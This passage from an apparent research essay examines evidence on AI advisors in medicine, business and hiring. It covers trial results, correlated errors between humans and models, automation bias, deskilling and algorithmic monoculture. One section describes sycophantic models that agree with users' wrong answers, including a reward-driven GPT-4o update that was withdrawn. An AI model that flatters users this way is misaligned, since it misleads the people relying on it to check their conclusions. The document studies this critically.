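In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with health, work or relationships or about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, as did 62% of those with the most severe problems. But the well-being of people who had discussed a problem was no better or worse than that of those who had talked about hobbies. In every group, about 6 to 8% developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety.

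People in the trial acted on a model's advice in their own lives, including on serious matters, with no measurable lasting benefit or harm on average. The harm might have been slightly greater without the study's safety filter, which blocked advice to 22 participants. Because everyone talked to the model, we can't tell from the trial how they would have done with a friend's advice or with none.

### Trials where help is scarce

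The case that an AI advisor helps is strongest where people have little access to good advice. In Rwanda, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) compared answers from language models and local clinicians. The models did better on all 11 measures. Gemini-2 beat general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale, at less than 1/500 of the cost per answer.

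Patients have gained much less in trials. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, studied 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma treat most patients and often have no senior colleague to ask. They randomly assigned 52 officers to work with an AI assistant that commented on their notes and plans, and 51 to work without it. Among 9,347 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but chance could explain this (95% confidence interval: 45% lower to 8% higher).

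The assistant did improve the documented diagnoses and treatment plans, which experts were more likely to judge appropriate when the officer had AI help. The experts also reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and considered 92% of them safe or mostly safe, yet the officers fully followed the advice in only a fifth of these cases. In most cases, the experts thought the officer's choice to follow or ignore the advice was unjustified. Like the American physicians who gained almost nothing from GPT-4, the officers may have missed a benefit by following the advice too little. The assistant could also have had an effect on patients that was too small for the trial to detect, since so few treatments failed in either group.

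*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) also found that reviewers rated AI-assisted treatment plans more favorably, but physicians on site saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. Laboratory tests showed that the AI had reduced needless tests for malaria and added needless ones for urinary infections and anemia, without detecting significantly more illness.

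In these two trials the AI advised health workers. Trials that gave chatbots directly to patients have mostly measured how the consultation went. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports one with 2,069 patients at two Chinese health centers, where the chatbot took the medical history and suggested tests, as a primary care doctor normally would. Specialists then spent 3.1 minutes with each patient instead of 4.4, and they rated the coordination of care much higher. *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them* is the developers' account of another trial, with more than 2,100 participants, in which a chatbot designed with local communities improved health awareness and the quality of consultations. Both results are encouraging for people who would otherwise reach a specialist unprepared, but neither shows that patients became healthier.

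None of these trials followed people who had no doctor and compared those who got a chatbot with those who got nothing, so none directly tests the argument from access. The closest evidence is from business. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a five-month field experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, some of whom got an AI assistant based on GPT-4. Without it, most of them would presumably have relied on their own judgment or that of people around them.

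On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenues or profits. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports opposite effects on two groups of owners. The assistant lowered the performance of businesses that were already doing badly by nearly 10%, and may have raised that of businesses doing well by more than 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose different advice to carry out. The struggling owners, who most needed an advisor, were apparently less able to tell which suggestions would work.

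## Do independent checks survive?

A bad suggestion does less harm if someone catches it before anyone acts on it. For example, a doctor might ask a colleague to look at a scan, or a tenant might show a landlord's letter to a second friend. Many breast-screening programs, including Germany's, have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes. The forgone-benefit view depends on people continuing to make such checks after a model replaces one of their advisors. Even if they do, the checks may catch fewer errors than before.

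### What a second judgment adds

Suppose two reviewers look for faults in the same documents, and each misses a fault with probability p. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability p². If their misses tend to coincide, the probability is higher:

probability that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same faults. The added term is the covariance of the misses. For two equally accurate advisors, ρ equals the error consistency κ in the fracture example. The table shows the results when each reviewer misses one fault in ten.

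| ρ | Faults that both miss | Share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At ρ = 0.5, a reviewer who finds 90% of all faults finds only 45% of those a colleague has missed. A checker's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the value of the check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends several independent layers of safeguards so that one layer can prevent harm if another fails.

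The formula counts only misses. A second reviewer also raises some false alarms, which is why screening programs may send disputed mammograms to a meeting or an arbitrator.

A check can fail because nobody performs it, because the checker copies the advice, or because the checker would have made the same mistake unaided. Each of these failures has the same effect as a higher ρ. Where nobody checks, every mistake gets through, just as it would at ρ = 1. If the checker accepts the advice without thought in a share c of cases, and in the rest makes a judgment whose errors have a correlation of ρ₀ with the advisor's, then overall

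ρ = c + (1 − c)ρ₀

With c = 0.4 and ρ₀ = 0.5, ρ is 0.7, and the pair misses 7.3% of faults. If the checker stopped copying, the pair would still miss 5.5%, so telling people to think for themselves removes only the misses caused by copying.

This matters especially for a human simulator, because it repeats the errors its human checkers are likely to make. In the earlier example of slips and shared errors, the simulator is wrong only on the 10 questions in 100 that mislead everybody, so a person who checks it catches none of its mistakes. In the milder example, where 40% of people get the 10 hard questions right, a typical person gets 76% of all questions right but catches only 40% of the simulator's mistakes.

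A useless check adds risk if people believe two separate judgments agree and so skip a check that draws on different evidence, such as a blood test or a specialist who remembers how the patient reacted to a drug. The useless check isn't an added risk in itself, because two people who checked each other in the first example would also be left with the 10 shared errors.

### Copying or shared error?

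When a doctor and a model give the same wrong diagnosis, the doctor may have copied it or reached it unaided. To separate the two, researchers need to know how often doctors make the model's mistake without seeing its answer. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

Thirteen family physicians in Madrid's health service held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 randomly selected consultations, they saw live suggestions from a commercial diagnostic assistant. In the other 120, the assistant still produced suggestions, but the physicians didn't see them. The assistant's top suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations and 47 of the 120.

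Physicians who saw a wrong suggestion gave that same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for physicians who didn't see it. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). After adjustment, it was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval, −3 to 37).

The 19 matching errors can't be copies. If the same 40% rate of shared error applied to the physicians who saw the suggestions, about 21 of their 29 matching errors would have happened anyway, and copying would explain about 8. This estimate is uncertain enough that copying might explain anywhere from none of the 29 to well over half. Still, anyone who saw only those 29 cases and attributed them all to automation bias would probably have overstated its effect several times over.

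The physician and the assistant may have shared errors partly because the assistant heard only the conversation that the physician led. If the physician didn't ask about a symptom, the assistant didn't learn of it. Ordinary chatbot users create the same problem when they leave out important symptoms, as many did in the British study by Bean and colleagues. The simulated patients may also have caused some of the shared errors. They ran on a version of GPT-4o, as did part of the assistant, and an odd description of a symptom could have misled both the physician and the assistant.

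The published counts also allow a rough estimate of how often physicians were right when the assistant was wrong. Assuming that physicians who matched a correct suggestion were always right, those who couldn't see the suggestions were right in 14 of 47 such cases (30%), compared with 6 of 51 (12%) for those who could. Where the assistant was right, seeing its suggestion raised physicians' accuracy from 64% to 82%. Correct suggestions therefore raised accuracy by about as much as wrong ones lowered it, so an assistant would help overall if it was right more than about half the time, and this one was right in 62% of cases.

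Physicians became less able to correct the assistant, but it still made them more accurate overall. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment, the correct one was among them in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. Their first diagnoses were also more accurate with the assistant, but that difference could be due to chance. The study found no clear difference in accuracy between the assistant alone and unaided physicians, which makes it one of the few tests of roughly human-level advice.

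These figures should be read with some caution. The researchers chose difficult cases, and physicians couldn't consult colleagues or reference works, so they had more to gain from the assistant than they would in a normal clinic. One of the three researchers also works for the company that makes the assistant.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a checker who doesn't copy the model has to decide how much weight to give its agreement. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability that a chest X-ray showed various conditions, sometimes with an AI's estimate and sometimes without it. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved theirs closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average.

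To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine evidence. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent, because separate pieces of evidence simply add up on that scale. In simplified form,

log-odds with AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds without AI

For a perfect reasoner, b and d are both 1, and "evidence from the AI" includes only what the AI adds to what the reasoner has already seen. For radiologists, the estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. In the best-fitting version, they also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own information, although both came from the same X-ray and were highly correlated.

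An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose one X-ray in ten shows a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 50%, and the AI puts it at 30%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence takes it as a further sign of disease, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. The radiologist would then multiply the odds by (0.3/0.7) / (0.1/0.9), or about 3.9, which raises the estimate from 50% to 79%. Even with the AI's evidence weighted at only 0.26, the estimate rises to 59%. But the AI has probably analyzed the same shadow and rated it a weaker sign of disease than the radiologist did. The radiologist's estimate should then fall toward 30%.

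Agarwal and colleagues observed this pattern. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their own estimates on average, whereas a perfect reasoner would have lowered theirs. The AI made radiologists less accurate when it was uncertain and more accurate when it was confident that a condition was absent, and these effects roughly canceled out. They conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone.

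The experts gave the AI little weight, which is evidence against a general habit of deferring to machines. But they saw only a probability, and a page of argument from a chatbot might have moved them further. Their neglect of overlap is more worrying for human simulators, whose evidence and errors overlap with their users' more than most. A radiologist may feel much surer because a human simulator agrees, but the agreement mainly shows that other radiologists would say the same.

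Radiologists' estimates did move about 4% closer to the correct answers when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked. The correct answers were the average judgments of five chest specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. This is a reasonable standard, but if all five specialists had made the same mistake, the experiment would have treated it as correct. Researchers who evaluate a model can therefore miss shared errors, as can the people who use it.

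### When the model agrees with its user

People also use models to check their own conclusions. This works badly if the model is sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with what the user already believes. In effect, it simulates the user instead of a typical evaluator.

Suppose a user and a model would each get 70% of two-option questions right on their own. The user states an answer and asks the model to check it. With probability s the model repeats the user's answer, and otherwise it judges independently. The correlation ρ then equals s.

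| s | Model's accuracy | User's mistakes that the model disputes | Chance that the user is right when the model agrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 35% | 75% |
| 1 | 70% | 0% | 70% |

The models in all three rows give human-level advice, but the last one's agreement is worthless as a check. A developer who measured only accuracy couldn't tell the models apart. Users would notice a difference, but they might well prefer the model that always agrees.

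That preference can affect training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that agreement with a user's views was one of the best predictors of which answers people preferred. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the tested assistants' accuracy fell by up to 27%. Those assistants are long out of date, but the incentive remains wherever developers train on users' approval. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too agreeable, and attributed the problem partly to a new training reward that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

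Friends also tell people what they want to hear. In the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues, both the human advisors and ChatGPT-5.5 hardly ever challenged a participant's plan. Sycophancy adds risk when the model replaces someone who would have objected, such as an accountant with a professional duty to point out mistakes.

### Why a backup can make people careless

So far we have assumed that each reviewer's miss rate stays the same when a partner joins. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper about guards at nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan explains why it might not. One reason more guards may not mean more security is what he calls social shirking, where each guard relaxes because others are on duty. Another is overcompensation, where managers who feel well protected take more risks. A clinic might overcompensate by giving each doctor more patients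 because software is there to catch mistakes.

The two-reviewer formula shows how much carelessness it takes to cancel the benefit of a backup. A careful reviewer working alone misses 10% of faults. If two reviewers make unrelated errors, each has to miss about 32% of faults before the pair does as badly as the careful reviewer alone. If their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, each has to miss only 17%. Moderate carelessness therefore matters much more when the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

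Hospitals that use AI often rely on a doctor to catch its errors. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality calls the clinician the "final filter" and warns that people monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones. If a model is seldom wrong, its user gets little practice at spotting errors and little reward for looking for them.

However, two human reviewers can also rely on each other too much, so Sagan's argument supports an added risk only if people check less carefully when working with a machine than with a colleague. Evidence on how long people take is mixed. Physicians in the simulated consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant, and the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment took about 4% longer with the AI, though some of the extra time must have gone into reading the AI's output. The British mammogram readers mentioned earlier spent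 less time on the cancers that their AI had missed.

### Does the ability to check fade?

People who rely on a model for years may lose the skill they need to check it. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) use a mathematical model to show how this could happen even in a well-run organization. The organization finds errors with both staff and an automated checker, and must pay to keep its staff in practice. As the checker improves, it leaves fewer errors for skilled staff to catch while it is working, so paying for less practice makes financial sense.

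In their numerical example, a more informative checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3% when it is working. The organization then stops paying for routine practice. If the checker breaks down, staff at first detect 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in the organization with the worse checker. Retraining reduces this gap to 6 percentage points within ten periods. Even if staff never regained their skill during a breakdown, the organization with the better checker would detect more errors overall unless the checker was down more than about 19% of the time.

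These calculations use assumed costs and rates of forgetting, so they show that the effect is possible, not that it is common. The example also assumes that people notice the breakdown and start retraining, but they would get no such warning from a human simulator that repeats a shared error.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez reviews, studied 19 experienced doctors in four centers that had begun using software to highlight possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they did without it in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall.

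A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
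| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after the software. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower afterward (95% confidence interval, 24% lower to 12% higher). In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using the software in other procedures when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A loss of vigilance might therefore be real but temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the software, since it didn't help them find more polyps. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a Japanese study in which detection without AI held steady over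 three years, although growing experience could have hidden a loss.

Any loss of unaided skill has to be weighed against what doctors gain while using the software. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that, across more than 334,000 colonoscopies in US veterans' hospitals, adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at sites that adopted such software and fell slightly at the others.

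Spotting a growth on a screen is different from making a diagnosis or judging a legal argument. Gan and Gan cite simulator research in which airline pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control better than the thinking skills needed to fly by hand. If that pattern holds elsewhere, advice that replaces reasoning could damage skill more than software that highlights part of an image. Some regulators already require regular practice. US airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days, and nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter.

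### A trial that removed most second readings

The strongest evidence that people can safely give up some human checks comes from breast screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the trial ran from April 2021 to December 2022.

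In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Lund University explains that the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The number of readings fell by 44%, which implies that nearly nine women in ten had one human reader instead of two. That reader could also see the software's assessment, so the human opinion wasn't fully independent of it.

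Screening nevertheless improved, according to *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) and an earlier analysis of cancers found at screening.

| Result | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
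| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Interval cancers matter here because they can include cancers that both the radiologist and the software missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This showed that AI-supported reading was not unacceptably worse, but not that it reduced interval cancers.

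The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of all cancers found at or between screenings. Most of the rise therefore comes from the additional cancers found at screening, some of which might never have harmed the women. The trial didn't measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. It also didn't test whether radiologists became worse at reading scans without the software.

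MASAI shows that fewer human readings need not mean worse results. But the women in the AI group still had a second judgment, because the software replaced the missing radiologist. The software may have been more accurate than a radiologist, or less likely to make the same errors as the remaining reader. Developers can train such software on biopsy results, which don't depend on how radiologists read the image.

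Less overlap alone could produce an improvement of this size. Suppose each radiologist misses 35 cancers in 100, and a cancer counts as found if either reader spots it. With ρ = 0.6, two radiologists together miss 26. If equally accurate software replaces one of them and ρ falls to 0.3, the pair misses 19. The sensitivities in MASAI correspond to about 26 and 20 missed cancers in 100.

A human simulator with the same accuracy could have the opposite effect. Suppose the radiologists miss so many cancers because 35 of the 100 are hard to see. Each radiologist misses 85% of those and 8% of the others, so each again misses about 35 in total, and both miss the same 26. A model that gives the typical radiologist's answer would miss all 35 hard cancers and none of the others. It would be as accurate as the radiologist it replaced, but it would never catch a hard cancer that the remaining radiologist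 had missed. Together they would miss about 30 cancers in 100, instead of 26.

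## Is it worse when many people receive the same mistake?

People who make their decisions separately can still get the same wrong answer if they all ask the same model. Suppose 1,000 people want to know whether two medicines are safe together, and each has a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer. If they ask 1,000 advisors who err independently, 50 people will get a wrong answer on average. If they all ask one model that tells everyone the same thing, the average is still 50, but there is a 95% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 5% chance that everybody does.

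The standard deviation measures how far the number of errors typically falls from its average. For N people who each face an error with probability p,

standard deviation = √( N·p(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)ρ] )

Here ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors.

| ρ | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 50 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 69 |
| 1 (wholly shared) | 50 | 218 |

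Even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation, because shared errors don't average out in a large group the way independent errors tend to.

The correlation between errors, ρ, can be below 1 even when everyone uses the same model. A model's mistake about a medicine doesn't affect a tenant who asks about a deposit, and two people with the same problem may describe it differently and get different answers. Human advisors' errors are also correlated, since doctors, for example, read the same textbooks. The added risk depends on how much more correlated errors become when a model replaces those advisors.

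In the earlier example, 80% of people get each of the 90 easier questions right, but only 40% get each of the 10 harder ones right. Suppose 1,000 people all need the answer to the same question, chosen at random from these 100. They ask either 1,000 separate human advisors or a human simulator that gives the majority answer.

| Question | Wrong answers from human advisors | Wrong answers from the simulator |
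| --- | --- | --- |
| One of the 90 easier ones | about 200 | 0 |
| One of the 10 harder ones | about 600 | 1,000 |
| Average | 240 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 121 | 300 |

The simulator makes fewer mistakes on average than the individual advisors, but its worst outcome is worse. A model that gave everybody the same answer and was wrong as often as the advisors, 24% of the time, would have a standard deviation of about 427 mistakes without a lower average to compensate.

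### When the spread matters

Each person has a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer whether or not the errors are shared. If the losses are separate and add up, as when tenants lose deposits to different landlords, sharing the errors doesn't change the expected harm.

Shared errors are worse than independent ones when harm grows faster than the number of errors. If twice as many errors do four times as much harm, expected harm is proportional to the average of the squared number of errors. That average is about 2,550 with independent errors and 50,000 with wholly shared ones, so expected harm is nearly 20 times as high. Financial markets can work like this, because each investor who sells by mistake lowers the price for all the others. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in simulated markets, gives the Flash Crash of 2010 as a precedent. Trading algorithms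 with similar rules reacted together and briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value.

Limited capacity to repair mistakes has a similar effect. Suppose a legal-aid office can help 100 people who received bad advice. If errors are independent, more than 100 people will almost never need help. If errors are wholly shared, there is a 5% chance that 1,000 people need help and 900 don't get it, so an average of 45 people go without help.

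A group also loses the benefit of voting if its members all repeat the same AI's answer. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) explains that majority votes work well if the members are individually better than chance and their errors aren't highly correlated. If 11 committee members are each right 70% of the time, independently, their majority decision is right about 92% of the time. If all 11 repeat the answer of one model that is also right 70% of the time, the committee is right 70% of the time.

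Shared errors can also be less harmful than independent ones. Suppose an attacker sends a fraudulent email to 1,000 employees and needs only one of them to trust it. If each employee independently has a 5% chance of being fooled, a break-in is almost certain. If they all follow the same advisor, and it has a 5% chance of being fooled, the chance of a break-in is 5%.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lower total quality

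In these examples, shared errors change the spread without changing the average accuracy of individual answers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones, can also lower the average quality of decisions when people compete for the same things.

In the main model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The human evaluators are equally accurate and err independently. The firms choose in a random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available. Total quality is the combined value of the two people hired.

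In an invented example, there are three candidates, one excellent and two ordinary. A human evaluator ranks the excellent candidate first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Otherwise, each ranks the excellent candidate second or third with equal probability. Both always put the ordinary candidates in random order. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate.

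| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses a human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 40% | 47.5% |
| Firm uses a human | 37.5% | 40.6% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each has a 40% chance of hiring the excellent candidate, compared with 40.6% when both use humans. The chance that one of them hires this candidate falls from about 81% to 80%.

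The loss comes from the firm that hires second. If both firms use the algorithm and it fails to rank the excellent candidate first, the second firm picks the next candidate on the same list, who is the excellent one only half the time. A separate human evaluator would have found the excellent candidate 62.5% of the time. The best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other a human, which gives an 85% chance that one of them hires the excellent candidate. This arrangement doesn't last, because the firm with the human evaluator gains by switching to the algorithm.

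Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this trap exists at every level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list must be worth more on average than the second choice on the same list. Second, the firm hiring second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Then there is an algorithm more accurate than the humans that both firms will choose, even though their hires would be better if both used humans.

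The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the humans. A firm whose rival uses it would prefer an independent human evaluator. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually becomes indifferent between the two. If both firms use the algorithm at that point, each does as well as it would with a human evaluator against a rival with the algorithm. Each would do better if both used human evaluators, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates available. If the algorithm is slightly better than this, both firms strictly prefer it, even though both would still do better if they both used human evaluators.

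The effect can be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, total quality falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking has no effect, and under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one. A much more accurate algorithm also avoids the loss, which in the invented case means ranking the excellent candidate first more than 62.5% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

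Two firms make slightly worse hires when they share an algorithm that is only as accurate as human evaluators. If the algorithm and the humans each rank the excellent candidate first 50% of the time, one of the firms hires this candidate 75% of the time with the shared algorithm, compared with 81% with the humans. Firms that cared only about quality wouldn't both adopt it, but the algorithm may be so much cheaper that each firm accepts the worse hires.

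### Do different models make different mistakes?

People might avoid shared errors by using models from different companies, but only if those models fail on different questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another 12,032. They counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

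| Set of questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 71 models | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more when they came from the same company or were built on the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. This comparison probably exaggerates the connection between models, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two people who had never met might well choose the same one.

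Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If each firm used a different model, about 20% would get none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. If all 20 firms used the same model, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same quarter.

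When the simulation also gave each firm a single job to fill, firms that all used the same randomly chosen model hired the worst people, as rated by humans. Firms did best with the latest model from each company, although those models' errors were more correlated than those of a random selection. Greater accuracy can therefore outweigh a loss of variety, but an AI advisor that is only as accurate as the human advisors it replaces offers no such gain.

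Newer models still tend to get the same questions wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.38 to 0.46 among 15 frontier models on two sets of questions. All 15 models were wrong on about 3% of the questions in each set. A standard statistical model with the same average correlation predicts 0.1% on one set and 0.5% on the other, so the average correlation can hide how often all the models are wrong at once. The 3% figures represent only 16 questions in one set and 6 in the other, and a few mistakes in the answer keys would inflate them.

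The measured correlation between models' errors also depends on the method used. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the errors of 15 small models estimating quantities had a correlation of 0.83 by the usual method, but 0.64 to 0.67 by methods that limit the influence of extreme cases.

People also tend to be wrong about the same things. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three people labeling pictures were all wrong 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The figure was 2.7 times for people judging emotions in video clips and for people forecasting events. Correlated errors between models are therefore not enough to show that models have made matters worse.

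### What counts as too much agreement?

Two models can fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right, or 70% overall. Suppose also that the models' errors are independent among questions of the same difficulty. Both models are then wrong on about 15% of all questions, compared with 9% if each had a 70% chance of getting any question right. The correlation between their errors is about 0.30.

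Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much this matters. They reanalyzed the two sets of multiple-choice questions that Kim and colleagues had used, with a formula from educational testing:

probability of a right answer = Φ(a·θ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Any correlation left over is beyond what ability and difficulty would produce. The models appeared strongly correlated when Jo and colleagues ignored differences in difficulty, but most of the correlation disappeared when they accounted for those differences, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

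This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model shares a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard, and the formula treats the shared failure as normal. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when nearly every model is part of it. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, they found hardly any excess correlation. The correlation among those models appeared when the researchers added models from other companies, which correctly answered some of the questions OpenAI's models had missed.

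Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible formula can explain away any pattern of agreement. They recommend that researchers decide in advance which causes of agreement to treat as normal, and test whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable choices. On the larger and more varied set of models, they conclude that some monoculture remains, because the models' clusters matched their developers more closely than their strengths.

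An office that has to repair 1,000 mistakes at once has the same problem whether the models failed because the question was hard or because they had the same training data. But for added risk, the baseline is the human advisors people would otherwise have asked. If those advisors would have failed on the same hard questions, the model hasn't created the shared failure. So far, the published correlations between models are of little help in judging this, because few studies measure models and the advisors they might replace on the same decisions.

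### Does a shared model shut people out?

Critics of monoculture often worry that one faulty algorithm will reject a job applicant everywhere. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found such cases in the records of pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The records cover about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, which is more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions before fewer than 0.1% of them were rejected from every one, compared with 10 positions if decisions were independent.

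The researchers also looked at an earlier study of 83,000 applications to large American firms. In that study, the share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was very close to what independent decisions would produce, which suggests that the algorithms made a difference. But researchers had sent those applications themselves, and invented applicants probably differ less in quality than real ones do. Some of the difference between the studies could therefore come from real applicants who were unsuitable for every job they chose.

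Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the objection that monoculture, in which many firms use the same algorithm, excludes more people. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be jobless whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere hires the next person on its list, so a candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by another. Sharing an algorithm may change who is left out, but it isn't clear that this makes a particular race or sex more likely to be excluded. One biased algorithm could rank a whole group last, but separate algorithms can also leave a whole group jobless even if none of them ranks it last.

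This reply is convincing where the number of places is fixed, but it doesn't carry over well to advice, because correct advice isn't scarce. When a model misses one patient's illness, no other patient gets a correct diagnosis as a result. Suppose a patient has a rare illness that each of three doctors would miss half the time, independently. All three would miss it 12.5% of the time. If all three instead repeat the answer of one model that also misses it half the time, they will all miss it 50% of the time. Hedden and Raghavan mainly discuss hiring and similar markets, and leave medicine to future work.

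### What is lost when the shared source is only as good

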